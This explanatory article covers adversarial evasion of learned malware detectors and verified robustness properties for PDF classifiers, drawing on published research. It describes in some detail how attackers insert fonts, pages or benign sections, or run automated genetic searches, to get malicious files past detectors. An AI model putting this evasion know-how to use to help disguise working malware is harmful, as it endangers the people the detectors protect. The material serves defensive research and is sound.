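# Malware classifiers with verified robustness to inserted and deleted content

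## What does a learned malware detector see in a file?

A malware classifier is a program that labels files as malicious or benign. In traditional antivirus products, analysts supply signatures that match known attacks. A learned classifier gets its rules from examples. Its developers collect files already known to be malicious or benign, and a training algorithm adjusts the classifier until its verdicts mostly match those labels. Such classifiers do very well on files that nobody has altered to fool them, but much worse when an attacker edits a malicious file until the verdict changes. One response is verified robustness, a mathematical proof that no edit of a stated kind, such as inserting pages, can turn a malicious verdict into a benign one. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained what they describe as the first PDF malware classifiers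 with this kind of robustness.

*Hidost* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2016) gives several reasons why PDF documents suit attackers. People open documents more readily than they launch programs. Document viewers are complex, and researchers keep finding new vulnerabilities in them. The format also leaves a lot of room to hide malicious content.

A detector can examine such a file with dynamic or static analysis. Dynamic analysis opens the file inside a sandbox, a sealed-off test machine, and records what happens. Static analysis inspects the file without running anything in it. Dynamic analysis tends to be more accurate, but it is too slow for a busy network and needs a test machine for every version of the reader software that an attack might target. Static analysis is orders of magnitude faster, but it misses files that contain no attack code and fetch it from elsewhere after opening. The detectors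 below all use static analysis.

### The tree inside a PDF

A PDF has a header with the format version, a body with the content, a cross-reference table with the position of each object in the body, and a trailer that points to the object where reading starts. The objects in the body contain nearly everything of interest. Many are dictionaries, which are lists that pair names (written with a leading slash) with values. A value can be a number, text, another dictionary, or a reference to another object by its number. A stream is a dictionary followed by a run of bytes, which are often compressed and can contain a script.

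This example of a malicious PDF, modelled on one from Chen and colleagues, has four objects. Object 1 is the root, and its /OpenAction entry makes the PDF reader run the JavaScript in object 2 as soon as the file opens. Object 2 is a stream that holds the exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw in the reader. Object 3 is the list of pages, and object 4 is the only page.

```
Root (object 1)
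├── /Type
├── /OpenAction
│   ├── /S              the action is "run JavaScript"
│   └── /JS             → object 2, the script
│       ├── /Filter     how to decode the bytes
│       └── /Length     how many bytes there are
└── /Pages              → object 3, the list of pages
    └── /Kids           → object 4, the page
        └── /Parent     → back to object 3
```

The last line shows that the structure is not a tree, because the page refers back to the list that contains it. A program that followed every reference would loop forever. Šrndić and Laskov (2013), in *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*, turned this graph into a tree with a breadth-first search. Their program visits everything one step from the root, then everything two steps away, and so on, and does not descend again into an object it has already visited. Each object therefore gets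 its shortest path from the root. The program also sorts the entries of each dictionary before it descends, because the PDF standard prescribes no order and the same structure has to yield the same paths every time.

### Paths and counts

A learned classifier bases its verdict on a list of numbers called a feature vector, so the tree has to be converted into one. Šrndić and Laskov gave each path a value of 1 if it occurs in the file and 0 if it does not. They also tried using the number of times each path occurs and its share of all paths, but kept the binary values because they gave slightly better detection. Their 658,763 files contained over 9 million distinct paths. They kept only the 6,087 that occurred in at least 1,000 files, so the other paths have no effect on the verdict.

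Here is a vector for the example file, cut down to twelve paths. The right-hand column shows which of these paths Šrndić and Laskov found to be among the strongest signs of either class.

| Path | Value | Typical of |
|---|---|---|
| /Metadata | 0 | benign files |
| /Names/JavaScript | 0 | malicious files |
| /OpenAction | 1 | malicious files |
| /OpenAction/JS | 1 | malicious files |
| /OpenAction/JS/Filter | 1 | |
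| /OpenAction/JS/Length | 1 | |
| /OpenAction/S | 1 | malicious files |
| /PageLayout | 0 | benign files |
| /Pages | 1 | |
| /Pages/Count | 0 | benign files |
| /Pages/Kids | 1 | benign files |
| /Type | 1 | benign files |

Read from top to bottom, the file is now the vector x = (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1), which leaves out the script itself. A file with the same structure whose script only displays a greeting would have the same vector, so the classifier would have to give both files the same verdict. The vector does reflect the habits of people who make malicious PDFs. For instance, they tend to leave out metadata to keep the file small, and they often omit entries that a well-formed document would have, such as the page count.

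Šrndić and Laskov named their 2016 version Hidost. It merges paths that mean the same thing, so fonts called F1 and F42 no longer count as different features, and it can also record numerical values. Later authors use the name more loosely. The number of features varies with the version and the data. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) uses 961 merged paths, while Chen and colleagues extracted 3,514 binary features from their own training files. Below, "Hidost features" means the binary features, which record only whether a path is present.

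PDFrate, the other detector that researchers attack most often, searches a file's raw bytes for patterns instead of parsing its tree. Smutz and Stavrou (2012) describe it in *Malicious PDF Detection using Metadata and Structural Features*. It computes 202 features from the matches. Some are counts of keywords such as /Font, /JavaScript or /JS. Others measure fields, such as the number of characters in the name of the software that produced the file, or combine two quantities, such as the number of pages relative to the size of the document. For the example file, the counts would be 1 for /JavaScript, 1 for /JS, 0 for /Font and 4 for objects. This method works on malformed files that defeat a proper parser, but it misses anything inside a compressed stream.

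Someone who pastes a long benign document into a malicious PDF can push PDFrate's page count as high as they like, and many other counts rise with it, but inserting content can only change a Hidost feature from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues chose Hidost features because a proof of robustness needs a limit on how much an edit can change the classifier's input. Neither design keeps the full pattern of references between objects, which Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) use as a feature in *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries*.

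### False alarms when nearly everything is benign

From the feature vector the classifier computes a score, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. PDFrate is a random forest, a collection of 1,000 decision trees that each vote on the file, and its score is the share of votes for "malicious". Lowering the threshold catches more malware and also flags more innocent files. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign files that the classifier calls malicious:

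FPR = benign files flagged ÷ all benign files

False positive rates well under 1% are normal in this field, but whether they are negligible depends on how much malware there is to find. Smutz and Stavrou ran PDFrate on 100,000 PDFs, nearly all from about six days of traffic on a university network. Of these, 297 were malicious. With the threshold at half the votes, PDFrate caught all 297 but also flagged 243 of the 99,703 benign files, a false positive rate of 0.244%, so nearly half of its alarms were wrong. With the threshold raised to 80% of the votes, it gave only 21 false alarms but missed 20 malicious files.

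The arithmetic behind this is general. If p is the share of files that are malicious and d is the share of malware that the classifier detects, then

share of alarms that are correct = p·d ÷ (p·d + (1 − p)·FPR)

When p is tiny, the second term in the denominator dominates unless the FPR is tiny too. On the campus traffic, an FPR of 2% would have produced about 2,000 false alarms alongside 297 real ones, and few security teams would keep using such a detector. People tend to overlook p when they judge a test by its accuracy, an error known as the base-rate fallacy. Chen and colleagues cite it as the reason a malware classifier cannot accept a high FPR in exchange for robustness.

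Laboratory test sets hide the problem because they contain a much larger share of malware than real traffic does. Both PDFrate and the classifiers of Chen and colleagues learned from the Contagio collection, which comes from a blog that shares malware samples. In March 2013, the blog posted 16,800 clean and 11,960 malicious files of several types for testing and research (Contagio, 2013). Chen and colleagues used 10,344 malicious and 8,994 benign PDFs from Contagio and set aside about 30% of them for testing. More than half of this data is malware, compared with 0.3% on the campus network. The test set is also small for measuring rare errors. It has 2,698 benign PDFs, so the FPR of 0.07% that Chen and colleagues report for their ordinary neural network amounts to two misclassified files. The malware is also old, dating from 2013 or earlier.

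### Changing the vector and changing the file

In an evasion attack, someone changes a malicious file so that it still works but the detector classifies it as benign. How hard this is depends partly on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including the features, internal weights and training data, and can calculate which change to the input would lower the malice score fastest. A black-box attacker cannot look inside the model, so they submit files and study the output, which may be a score or only the verdict. Black-box attackers may still know something about the model. Those in the experiments of Chen and colleagues know which features it uses and what type of model it is.

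The L0 distance, the number of features in which two vectors differ, is a common measure of how much an attacker had to change. Deleting the /Length entry from the example file and adding a /Metadata entry flips two of the twelve values, so the L0 distance is 2. The script would still run in many PDF readers, because they can decode a stream without a correct length. But L0 distance is only a rough guide to effort. Adding a hundred copies of the existing page would change no Hidost feature, since every path they contain is already there, while adding one elaborate page from another document might flip dozens.

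An attacker who changes the vector directly can also end up with something useless. If the attacker sets /OpenAction to 0 in the example but leaves /OpenAction/JS at 1, no PDF can have the resulting vector, because a path can't exist without its parent. Other changes give a valid PDF that no longer does anything. For example, if the attacker removes the /S entry that marks the action as JavaScript, the script never runs.

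Chen and colleagues measured how wide this gap can be. They let a white-box attacker flip any features, guided by the model's gradients (the calculated effect of each feature on the score). Judged on the vectors alone, the attack failed on an average of only 0.62% of the malware. When the researchers built real PDFs from the altered vectors by inserting or deleting the matching objects, it failed on 94.25%, because it had often broken the files. A second white-box attack, on classifiers made of decision trees, found an evasive vector for every one of 3,416 malicious test files, but none of the PDFs built from those vectors was still malicious because the attack had deleted the exploit.

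These results are a reason to distrust success rates measured only on vectors, which may be too high or too low. They do not show that evasion is hard, because both attacks looked for small or efficient changes to the vector and did not try to keep the exploit working. An attacker who needs the exploit to work would open each altered file in a sandbox and check that the harmful behaviour still occurs. Chen and colleagues did this for their black-box attacks, using 32 virtual machines running Windows XP and Adobe Reader 8.1.1. Even that check is imperfect, since their sandbox recognised only 495 of the 500 unaltered malicious PDFs they began with, all of which were known to contact the network when opened.

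## Why can adding harmless content fool a detector that is 99% accurate?

A detector's accuracy is the share of test files it classifies correctly. Researchers typically split one collection of files, train the detector on one part and test it on the rest. The files were collected before the detector existed, so nobody had altered them to fool it. A score of 99% therefore estimates how well the detector will do on new files that resemble the collection, but an attacker has a strong incentive to send one that doesn't.

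A detector's accuracy can drop on files from another source, even without an attacker. In *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) ran a published Hidost model on 1,384 malicious PDFs from Contagio. The model had scored over 99.9% on its developers' own data, but it detected only 502 of these files. Xu and colleagues had first taken each file apart and rebuilt it, which may explain some of the misses. A copy of PDFrate trained on Contagio files detected 1,378.

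### Clues that merely accompany malice

A training algorithm uses any feature that separates the two classes in its examples, even one unrelated to the harm. For example, almost every ordinary PDF contains fonts, but malicious PDFs rarely do, because an exploit needs no visible text and attackers seldom bother to add any. The absence of fonts is therefore an excellent sign of malware in a test set, but an attacker can add fonts without affecting the exploit. Such clues are called shortcut features, and Xu and colleagues call them non-robust features.

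In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov traced the problem to the reason people use machine learning, which is that it can infer a cause from its side effects when nobody knows how to recognise the cause directly. Developers pick side effects that are easy to compute, and attackers can study and change them.

A made-up detector with two clues shows how this goes wrong. Let J be 1 if a PDF runs JavaScript on opening and 0 if it doesn't, and let B be the number of benign-looking paths in the file, such as /Metadata or /PageLayout. The detector computes

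score = 3·J − 0.4·B

and calls the file malicious if the score is above zero. A malicious file with an opening script and no benign-looking paths scores 3. If someone inserts seven such paths, the score is 3 − 2.8 = 0.2 and the verdict is still malicious. With eight, it is 3 − 3.2 = −0.2 and the verdict is benign. The script is the same as before and still runs when the victim opens the file.

This detector could still classify every test file correctly if the malicious files all had seven benign-looking paths or fewer and the benign files with scripts that run on opening all had at least eight. The negative weight is useful because some benign documents run scripts on opening, and the detector would flag them without it. But the same weight lets an attacker get a malicious file classified as benign with eight insertions, and the test results would not show this.

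Real detectors combine their features in more complicated ways, which for a while seemed to protect them. Xu and colleagues report that in 2013 Šrndić and Laskov tested Hidost against what they considered the strongest conceivable attack of this kind, and the number of missed files rose only from 28 to 30 out of 5,000. But that attack worked on feature vectors and could only add features, and its failure showed only that one strategy didn't work.

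### Mimicry and reverse mimicry

In a mimicry attack, an attacker alters a malicious file until its features resemble those of a benign one. In a 2014 study, Šrndić and Laskov attacked PDFrate as it ran on its public website. They knew the definitions of 135 of its 202 features and could change 68, though they could only increase 33 of those. Their method added dummy content that PDF readers ignore but PDFrate counts. For each malicious file, they made 30 versions, each imitating a different benign file, and submitted to PDFrate only the version that did best against a substitute detector on their own computer.

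The attackers began with 100 malicious files, 97 of which had received PDFrate's maximum score of 100%. When they knew only the features, mimicry lowered the median score to about 42%. When they also had the training data and knew the type of model, it fell to 28%. With a threshold at half the votes, most of the altered files would have passed as benign in both cases. The attackers did this while controlling a third of the features, so a defender can't rely on keeping some features secret.

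An obvious defense is to add disguised malware to the training data, as Smutz and Stavrou had proposed for PDFrate. Šrndić and Laskov found that this worked well when the attack used the same disguise as the training data, but the retrained detector's accuracy fell below 10% against a different form of mimicry. Chen and colleagues point out that such retraining can also drastically raise the false positive rate.

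In reverse mimicry, the attacker starts with a benign file and places the malicious payload inside it. *Looking at the bag is not enough to find the bomb* (Maiorca, Corona and Giacinto, 2013) introduced the technique and demonstrated it against several PDF detectors. In the two-clue example, an ordinary document with 20 benign-looking paths scores −8. Adding an opening script raises the score to −5, still far below the threshold. The attacker doesn't need to add benign content because the host document already contains it. However, the payload has to fit into the host without much supporting structure. According to Xu and colleagues, the hand-crafted attack of 2013 worked only for simple payloads.

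### EvadeML

Both kinds of mimicry depend on a person's idea of how to disguise a file. To test detectors without relying on one, Xu and colleagues wrote EvadeML, a program that searches for evasive files by trial and error. It needs the detector's score for any file it submits and rough knowledge of the kinds of features the detector uses, but no access to the model.

The method is genetic programming, which imitates mutation and selection. EvadeML starts from a malicious PDF that the detector catches, called the seed, and makes a set of randomly altered copies. Each alteration deletes an object from the PDF's tree, inserts another object beside it, or replaces it. The new objects come from three benign documents. EvadeML opens every copy in a sandbox and checks whether it still tries to contact the same internet addresses as the seed. It then rates the copy. For PDFrate, the rating is

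fitness = 0.5 − PDFrate score, if the harmful behaviour is still there

and the lowest possible value if the behaviour has gone. A positive rating means that the search has succeeded, since the file still does harm and scores below the threshold of 0.5. Otherwise the best copies go through another round of changes, for up to 20 rounds. EvadeML also remembers sequences of changes that worked on one seed and tries them on the others.

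Xu and colleagues chose 500 seeds from the 10,980 malicious PDFs in their copy of Contagio. They excluded most of the rest because the files showed no network activity in the sandbox, and others because Hidost already missed them. EvadeML found an evasive version of every seed for both detectors. The search took less than six days on one desktop computer for the copy of PDFrate, or about 16 minutes per seed, and about two days for Hidost. Running files in the sandbox took up more than 90% of that time.

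Inserting a single page object was enough to get 155 of the 500 seeds past PDFrate. The table below shows how some of PDFrate's features changed in one file after EvadeML inserted several page objects. The file's score fell from 0.998 to 0.43. The last two columns give the effect of changing one feature at a time, first in the original vector and then in the evasive one.

| Feature | Original file | Evasive file | Drop in score if only this feature changes | Rise in score if only this feature changes back |
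|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fonts | 0 | 70 | 0.114 | 0.392 |
| Objects | 11 | 230 | 0.067 | 0.110 |
| File size in bytes | 36,028 | 503,739 | −0.001 | 0.005 |
| Pages | 1 | 68 | −0.004 | 0.004 |

The new pages fooled PDFrate mainly because they added fonts to the file. The page count itself made almost no difference. If the font count alone went back to zero, the score would rise to about 0.82 and PDFrate would detect the file again.

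Besides fonts and object counts, Xu and colleagues blame metadata and PDFrate's count of the JavaScript keyword. The PDF reader in the experiment ran the script even without the keyword, so the count was not a reliable measure of the attack. Hidost had similar weaknesses. Of the 2,859 evasive files that EvadeML produced against it, 761 had only gained features, which disproved the earlier belief that Hidost could withstand additions. Another 21 had only lost features, and the other 2,077 had both gained and lost some. Defending a detector only against insertions therefore leaves out much of what an attacker can do.

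EvadeML had some advantages that a real attacker may lack. It received exact scores, could submit any number of files, and faced detectors that never changed in response. Xu and colleagues accept that hiding the scores would make the search much harder and might defeat it. But an attacker can also develop files against a different detector. Files made to evade Hidost also evaded PDFrate for 388 of the 500 seeds. The reverse worked for only two seeds, because changes that alter PDFrate's counts have little effect on the paths Hidost checks.

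The seeds are also a narrow sample, since each of the 500 exploits one of two vulnerabilities in Adobe's PDF reader, catalogued in 2007 and 2009. So the 100% success rate doesn't measure what share of all PDF malware could evade these detectors, but it does show that two detectors with excellent test results had no defence against a fairly crude search. Xu and colleagues note that a failed search wouldn't have shown the detectors were robust, because a better search might still have succeeded. Chen and colleagues later built stronger versions of the search.

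Removing the blamed features would not solve the problem either. Xu and colleagues suspect that all of both detectors' features can be manipulated this way. They also doubt that more training data would help, because no collection can include malware that no one has written yet.

### Detectors that read raw bytes

A model that chooses its own features can still learn shortcuts. MalConv, one of several such detectors for Windows programs, is a neural network that takes the bytes of a program file directly, with no list of features from its developers. But its training data still contains the same accidental differences between malicious and benign files, and the network can learn them. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that such networks tend to rely on quirks of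 the file header that are neither benign nor malicious in themselves.

Windows programs also have plenty of room for extra content. Their format, Portable Executable, consists of headers followed by sections of code and data. The headers specify which parts of the file Windows loads, so a file can contain bytes that the program never uses. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026) describes how attackers can use redundancies in the format to insert, remove or replace content without breaking the program.

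Gibert and colleagues measured the effect on three detectors of this type, using 500 malicious programs of up to one megabyte each. They used a genetic search, guided by each detector's score, to choose the added content. The figures are the percentages of malware each detector caught.

| Detector | Unaltered | Sections from benign programs added | 4,096 bytes added after the headers | Existing sections enlarged | 10,000 bytes added at the end and in unused gaps |
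|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 94.2 | 26.2 | 35.6 | 22.2 | 85.0 |
| MalConvGCT | 95.0 | 93.8 | 76.8 | 62.6 | 70.2 |
| AvastConv | 97.8 | 58.8 | 31.2 | 20.6 | 93.6 |

AvastConv was the most accurate detector on unaltered malware but the least accurate once the attacker enlarged the sections. Material from benign programs barely affected MalConvGCT, a later variant of MalConv, but it missed more than a third of the malware under another attack. Testing it only with benign sections would have made it look robust.

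Published results for the same detector vary just as widely. *Adversarial Malware Generation in Linux ELF Binaries via Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) lists earlier experiments in which between 8.4% and almost 100% of the altered programs evaded MalConv. The experiments allowed different changes, so these rates are not directly comparable. The most successful attack succeeded mainly by adding text strings to the program's sections. Commercial antivirus products did better than MalConv in these experiments. One attack evaded MalConv 97.7% of the time but three leading products only 32% to 48% of the time, and another evaded leading products only 2.3% of the time on average. *EXE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for learned Windows detectors, still describes them as brittle against altered malware.

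### Why a limit on the size of the change does not help

Much of the theory of robust classifiers comes from image recognition, where researchers usually limit how much an attacker may change the input. Chen and colleagues mention one limit that lets each colour value change by at most 8 on a scale of 255. This makes sense for pictures because the attacker wants a person to see the same thing as before. If a picture of a cat changed so much that it no longer looked like a cat, the classifier would be right to change its answer.

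A malicious file has no such viewer, because the victim never sees the original to compare with the altered version. The attacker only has to preserve the program's function, a difference between malware and images that *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) also points out. As long as the exploit works, the attacker can add as much content as they like, up to practical limits such as a mail server's maximum attachment size. The PDF in the EvadeML example grew to 14 times its original size. Chen and colleagues cite a case in which making a malicious PDF longer was enough to get it past Gmail's scanner.

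Suppose the developers of the two-clue detector proved that adding up to five benign-looking paths to the malicious file with a score of 3 could not get it past the detector. The proof would be correct, because five paths only lower the score to 1. But it would offer little protection, because adding eight paths would get the file through and is hardly more work for the attacker than adding five.

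Altering one byte of a program's code can stop it from running, while adding a megabyte of unused data may do no harm. The number of changed bytes or features is therefore a poor measure of whether an attacker could make the change. A limit that fits malware has to specify the kind of edit, such as inserting pages, and allow the attacker any amount of it.

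## How can "inserted pages must not change the verdict" be stated exactly?

A robustness property puts a limit of this kind into exact form. It consists of a region, which is a set of altered versions of a malicious file, and a demand that the classifier call every one of them malicious. If R(x) is the region around the malicious file x, and f(x′) is the verdict on an altered version x′, then the property holds for x when

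f(x′) = malicious, for every x′ in R(x)

Because the property covers every version of a file in the region, proving it shows that none of them evades the classifier. A search by a program like EvadeML can fail even when an evasive version exists.

Because the region depends on x, the property can hold for one malicious file and fail for another. Chen and colleagues therefore checked it separately for each of 3,416 malicious test files and reported the share that passed. A new piece of malware would need its own check. A global property, proved for all possible inputs, would cover new files too, but most models don't have one.

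A bounded attacker can make any edit that the property covers, but no others. The bound applies only to the edits, so the attacker may still know the model's weights, its training data and how the defence works, and may pick pages from the most benign-looking documents. If the property holds for a file, none of this helps the attacker. An unbounded attacker can make any edit, and may succeed while knowing far less about the model. In their slides, Chen and colleagues concede that unbounded attackers can always evade the classifier.

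How useful a proof is therefore depends heavily on the region. Attackers can easily make changes that fall outside a region that is too small, as with the proof about five benign-looking paths in the two-clue example. If the region is too large, the classifier can only satisfy the property by flagging innocent documents as well.

### Counting branches instead of features

Chen and colleagues define their regions with a measure they call the subtree distance. A subtree is a branch directly under the PDF's root, together with everything below it. In the example PDF, the subtrees are /Type, /OpenAction and /Pages. To compute the distance between two files, they pool the subtrees of both, remove those that are identical in the two files, and count the rest.

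There is a catch in this definition. If a branch exists in both files but its contents differ, the pool contains an old version and a new one. They are not identical, so a literal count would give 2. Chen and colleagues clearly intend 1, since their slides explain distance one as arbitrary changes in one of the subtrees under the root. Comparing the branches by name gives the intended result:

d(x, x′) = the number of branch names b for which x_b differs from x′_b

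Here x_b is everything under branch b in file x, or empty if x has no such branch. Each branch that is added, removed or altered counts once.

The table applies this to the example PDF. The last column gives the L0 distance for the twelve-path vector used earlier.

| Edit | Branches that differ | Subtree distance | L0 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the script with another of the same structure | /OpenAction | 1 | 0 |
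| Remove the script's /Length entry | /OpenAction | 1 | 1 |
| Remove /OpenAction and everything below it | /OpenAction | 1 | 5 |
| Insert a long benign document's pages and a page count | /Pages | 1 | 1 |
| Insert the same pages and a /Metadata entry | /Pages, /Metadata | 2 | 2 |

The two measures differ much more with the full set of 3,514 features. A change to /Metadata can flip at most four features, while a change to /Pages can flip up to 1,195. An L0 limit that allowed any page insertion would have to let the attacker flip about a third of all features, anywhere in the file. A limit of four would rule out most insertions of real pages. The subtree distance is 1 for either change, however many pages the attacker inserts. In the Gmail evasion that Chen and colleagues use as an example, the altered file had 12,188 additional objects, all under /Pages, so the subtree distance was still 1.

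The subtree distance compares finished trees, so an edit to one branch can produce a distance of 2. Hidost keeps only the shortest path to each object. If an attacker adds a reference in another branch that gives a shorter path to an existing object, the object can move to that branch and the paths below it disappear from the old one, which changes both branches.

### Turning an edit into a box

The classifier works on feature vectors, so a region of files has to become a region of vectors. For each feature, Chen and colleagues write down the lowest and highest value that the permitted edits could give it. The set of vectors within these bounds is called a box. With two features it would be a rectangle, but here it has 3,514 dimensions, one for each feature.

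For an insertion in one branch, every feature in that branch may range from its current value to 1. For a deletion, it may range from 0 to its current value. Features outside the branch stay the same. The table shows three boxes for the example file.

| Path | Value now | Insertion in /Pages | Deletion in /OpenAction | Insertion in every branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| /Metadata | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 |
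| /Names/JavaScript | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| /OpenAction | 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| /OpenAction/JS | 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| /OpenAction/JS/Filter | 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| /OpenAction/JS/Length | 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| /OpenAction/S | 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| /PageLayout | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| /Pages | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| /Pages/Count | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| /Pages/Kids | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| /Type | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

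The box for /Pages is tiny here because the example has only twelve paths. With the full feature set, a malicious file with no /Pages branch would have 1,195 free features, which allow 2^1195 different vectors, a number with 360 digits. Two limits per feature, or 7,028 numbers in total, are still enough to describe the box.

Hidost features suit this treatment because their values are at most 1 and because each path starts with the name of one branch, so each feature belongs to one branch.

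PDFrate's counts have no such ceiling, and a font adds to the same count whichever branch it is in. A box for inserted pages would need enormous upper limits on many features. It would also contain many combinations that no insertion could produce, such as a million pages in a file of a few kilobytes. A box is tight if it contains little beyond what the edit can cause, and this one would be very loose. Monotone classifiers, whose malice score can never fall when a feature value rises, do not need an upper limit.

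### Five properties

Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *Certified Robustness Properties for Security Classifiers*, state the insertion and deletion properties for any distance k, where the attacker chooses the k branches. Their experiments used five versions, labelled A to E. Their feature set contains 42 branches.

| Property | The verdict must stay malicious after | Subtree distance | Boxes per test file |
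|---|---|---|---|
| A | any deletion in one branch | 1 | 4.6 on average |
| B | any insertion in one branch | 1 | 42 |
| C | any deletion in up to two branches | 2 | 10 on average |
| D | any insertion in up to 41 of the 42 branches | 41 | 42 |
| E | any insertion in any of the 42 branches | 42 | 1 |

"Any deletion" includes partial ones. If a file has a /Metadata branch with two entries below it, the attacker may delete either entry, both, or the whole branch.

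The number of boxes in the last column depends on the attacker's options, because each choice of branches needs its own box. Under B the attacker picks one of 42 branches, which makes 143,472 boxes for the 3,416 test files. Under D the attacker picks the one branch to leave alone, so the number is the same. Under E there is no choice to make, so each file needs only one box. Deletions need fewer boxes than B or D because an attacker can only delete from branches that the file already has. The example PDF has three branches, so it needs three boxes under A, one for each branch, and three under C, one for each pair. A property holds for a file only if the verdict stays malicious throughout all of that file's boxes.

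The region for C contains the region for A, because an attacker who may delete from two branches can choose to delete from only one. Likewise, the region for E contains the region for D, which contains the region for B. A proof for a larger region also covers any region inside it. But insertion and deletion regions share only the unaltered vector, so a classifier could satisfy E, the strictest insertion property, and still miss the malware after someone deletes a single entry.

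In the example file, the /Type branch is a single path that is already present, so an insertion there cannot change the vector. The box for D that leaves /Type alone is therefore identical to the box for E, even though D and E are defined differently.

Not all of the published results fit this nesting. Chen and colleagues trained one network for property E and proved E for 99.21% of the test malware, but they report only 91.86% for property B on the same network. By the definitions, E implies B, so B must hold for at least 99.21% of the files. Their checking method may have been less precise on the smaller boxes, or their program may not have built the boxes exactly as defined. In either case, the 91.86% figure is a poor measure of how well this network resists insertions in one branch.

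### Broken and harmless files inside the box

A box usually contains many vectors that do not represent working malware. The deletion box for /OpenAction in the example has five free features, so it contains 2^5 = 32 vectors. Only 11 of them could come from a real PDF, since the rest include a path without its parent. Of those 11, only the original vector and the one that lacks just the /Length entry can come from a deletion that leaves the script able to run. The other nine belong to files that have lost the script, the instruction to run it, or the information needed to decode it.

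Over-approximation replaces the exact set of working evasive files with a larger set that is easier to describe. The guarantee still holds, because a classifier that labels all 32 vectors malicious also labels the two useful ones malicious. The defender also doesn't have to decide which edits preserve the exploit, which would otherwise mean running every version in a sandbox. But a failed check does not prove that an attack exists. The only vectors the classifier labeled benign may be ones that no file can have, or ones from files that no longer do anything.

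Over-approximation can also cause false alarms. If an attacker deletes the whole /OpenAction branch from the example PDF, what remains is a harmless one-page document with no script, but property A still requires the classifier to classify it as malicious. This may matter little in practice, because an ordinary one-page document would normally include its page count under /Pages/Count. The example PDF lacks that path and a deletion can't add it, so the classifier can use it to tell real one-page documents from malware with its script deleted.

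Property E removes this way out. Its region includes versions of the example file with a page count, metadata and a page layout, and the vectors of some versions may match those of harmless documents that run a script on opening. If a benign file has the same vector as a file in the region, no classifier can satisfy the property and classify the benign file correctly. Features that distinguish the two files could resolve this conflict, but better training can't. Chen and colleagues accept harmless files in the region as long as the false positive rate on real benign files does not rise. They keep the subtree distance small partly for this reason.

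### Edits outside the regions

Property B covers an insertion in any one branch but not in two at once. Suppose a malicious file has a score of 3, the threshold is zero, and an insertion in any one branch can lower the score by at most 2. Property B then holds, because the score never falls below 1. But if insertions in two branches each lower the score by 2, and the reductions add up, an attacker who uses both brings the score to −1 and evades the detector. This may take hardly any extra effort, since an attacker can copy metadata and display settings from a benign document as well as pages. Properties D and E cover this attack.

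Even a classifier that satisfies all five properties has no guarantee against an edit that both inserts and deletes. The same arithmetic applies, with one reduction from an insertion and the other from a deletion. This gap is serious because about 73% of the evasive files that EvadeML produced against Hidost had both gained and lost features, so they would lie outside all five regions around the files they came from.

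Chen and colleagues do not define a separate property for replacing one object with another, because they regard replacement as a deletion combined with an insertion. They also write that properties A and B cover an attack that moves the exploit to another place in the file. But A covers only the removal and B only the addition, so a classifier can withstand each separately and still fail when the attacker does both. To cover replacement and moving, the region would have to let features change in both directions at once. This larger region would probably make the property harder to satisfy without false alarms.

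Reverse mimicry also falls outside the properties as Chen and colleagues define them, because it starts from a benign file and every region surrounds a malicious one. A proof depends only on the finished vector, so if someone had proved property E for a malicious file and the new file contained all of that file's paths, the proof would apply to the new file too. But a payload can work in its new host without all the structure that surrounded it in the old file. If even one of the old paths is missing, the new file has lost a feature as well as gained others, and it lies outside the region for E.

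## How can a detector be checked against every possible insertion at once?

Insertions under /Pages alone can produce 2^1,195 different feature vectors, a 360-digit number and far too many to test. A computer that had tested a billion every second since the Big Bang would have covered only about 4 × 10^26 of them. Testing a sample can't show that the detector is robust either, because an attacker needs only one evasive vector that the sample missed.

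A verifier is a program that checks the whole box in one calculation. It uses the lowest and highest values of each feature to compute a range for the malice score. If the bottom of that range is above the threshold, the detector classifies every vector in the box as malicious.

The argument depends on the range leaving nothing out. Let s(x′) be the score of a vector x′, and let T(R) be the range that the verifier computes for the box R. The analysis is sound if

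s(x′) lies in T(R), for every x′ in R

A sound range may be wider than necessary. A range that includes every number is sound for any classifier but proves nothing about its robustness. It is hard to compute a range narrow enough to be useful without taking too long.

### What proofs and attacks can establish

Chen and colleagues use two percentages to describe how well a classifier withstands a property. Verified robust accuracy (VRA) is the share of test malware for which the verifier proves that the property holds. Estimated robust accuracy (ERA) is the share that the classifier still detects after someone has tried a particular attack. If the attack stays within the property, the true share lies between them:

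VRA ≤ share of malware that really withstands the property ≤ ERA

The first inequality holds because a proof rules out every successful attack in the region, but the verifier may fail to find a proof for some robust files. The second holds because a file that withstands every attack in the region also withstands the one tested, but a weak attack may miss changes that would fool the classifier. VRA is therefore a lower bound on ERA for any attack within the same property, including attacks not yet invented, but not for attacks outside it.

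The detection rate under attack can be much higher than the VRA. Chen and colleagues retrained one network on PDFs with whole branches inserted or deleted, then tested it with a white-box attack limited to property B, insertion in one branch. For each branch, the attack calculates which missing path would do most to make the file look benign, adds it, and repeats until the verdict changes or the branch is full. The network still detected 84.6% of the malware, but its VRA for property B was 0. Based on these two figures alone, the true share of malware that stays detected under every such insertion could be anywhere from 0 to 84.6%.

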